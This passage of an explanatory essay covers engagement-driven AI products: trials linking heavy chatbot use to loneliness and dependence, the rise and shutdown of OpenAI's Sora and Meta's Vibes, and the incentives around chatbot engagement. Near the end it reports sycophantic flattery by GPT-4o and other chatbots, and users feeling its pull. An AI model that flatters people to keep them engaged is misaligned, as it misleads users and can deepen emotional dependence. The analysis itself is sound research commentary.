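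The same paper cites an experiment with a less alarming result. Researchers randomly assigned 183 people to chat with an AI companion or play word games every day for 21 days. Four weeks after the study ended, they found that the word games had been more habit-forming. This counts against the idea that companions are inherently addictive. But random assignment mostly reaches people who weren't looking for a companion, and people who are may react differently. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) describes earlier research in which lonely people turned to companions for relief, and continued use could then isolate them further.

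*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) describes a larger trial that OpenAI and MIT ran with 981 people over four weeks. The trial compared text with a neutral voice and an engaging voice, and personal conversations with impersonal and open-ended ones. It measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports that voice at first seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, but this advantage shrank among heavy users. In every version, people who used the chatbot more were lonelier and more dependent on it.

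That last result is only a correlation, because people chose how much to use the chatbot and lonely people may talk to it more. Everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether having one makes people lonelier. It also didn't compare a model trained for engagement with one that wasn't, which would be needed to test the prediction.

### Sora and Vibes

AI-generated video feeds looked like an obvious next step from TikTok. On 30 September 2025, OpenAI launched its Sora app, which let people make short videos from written prompts and share them. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reports that the app topped Apple's App Store chart and reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had.

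People soon lost interest in Sora. According to RCTV, monthly downloads fell from 3.33 million in November to 1.13 million in February. Only 2% of users were still active after 7 days, and 1% after 30. Dailey cites an estimate that in early December users spent an average of 13 minutes a day on Sora, compared with 90 on TikTok.

OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would close Sora, and the product has been unavailable since 26 April, according to the notice on OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025). Sora cost about $1 million a day and had about 500,000 users by the end, or roughly $2 a day per user, according to The Decoder's summary of a *Wall Street Journal* report. OpenAI also worried about copyright and the videos' effect on its brand, and it wanted the computing power for other products. The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* has since reported that the company may bring Sora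 back.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made himself learn to use TikTok while the company was developing Sora. *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he deleted the app after spending three hours on it one Saturday. The headline claims that OpenAI closed Sora for the same reason, but the reported costs and retention figures suggest that Sora was expensive to run and too few people kept using it.

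Meta's equivalent, Vibes, began as a feed inside the Meta AI app in September 2025. The app's daily users rose from about 775,000 to 2.7 million in the four weeks to 17 October, according to *Meta AI’s mobile app just crossed 2 million daily users* (Tom's Guide). Meta later tested Vibes as a separate app. AppGoblin estimates in *Vibes* that the Android version had about 1.4 million installs but only 136,000 monthly users by July 2026. These figures exclude iPhone users and people who watch Vibes in the Meta AI app.

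These failures are weaker evidence against generated content than they look. Sora and Vibes relied on users to come up with the videos, so neither was a system that learns what keeps a particular person watching and then makes more of it. They do show that unlimited, inexpensive content isn't enough to hold people's attention.

Some of the resistance may also depend on people knowing that AI made the content. *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity* (2026) finds that AI-written posts on LinkedIn are associated with more engagement, and cites research in which labelling content as AI-generated reduced engagement on TikTok. The LinkedIn result could partly reflect who uses AI to write, but readers are also bad at recognising AI-written text.

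### What restrains chatbots

The modest effects of recommenders are a poor guide to what chatbots could do. Netflix selects what enters its catalogue, but no editor vets each chatbot reply, and a chatbot can adapt to a person in the middle of a conversation. On the other hand, one company controls everything a chatbot is trained to write, whereas YouTube can't rewrite its uploaders' videos. OpenAI could replace a faulty model in about a day.

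Subscriptions weaken a chatbot company's incentive to maximise use more than they weaken Netflix's, because every extra reply uses costly computing power. In March 2026 OpenAI was shifting its attention to coding and business customers. But it was also testing advertisements in the free and cheap versions of ChatGPT, according to Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026). Advertising gives OpenAI a reason to want longer conversations. Constantin reports that OpenAI says it designs ChatGPT not to trap people.

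Dissatisfied users can also leave. ChatGPT's share of the chatbot app market fell from 69.1% to 45.3% in the year to January 2026, while that of Google's Gemini rose from 14.7% to 25.2%, according to figures cited by Fudan University. But competition may not discourage flattery. The people who tried the sycophantic GPT-4o in OpenAI's tests liked it, so a rival that flattered its users might attract new users, at least for a while.

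Some people resist flattery on their own. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found that some users who noticed it stopped conversing with the chatbot and used it only for practical tasks. But in focus groups on emotional support from chatbots, described in *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), people who recognised obvious flattery still felt its pull. People who withdraw from conversation also stop rating the replies, so a company that trains on ratings will learn mostly from those who stay.
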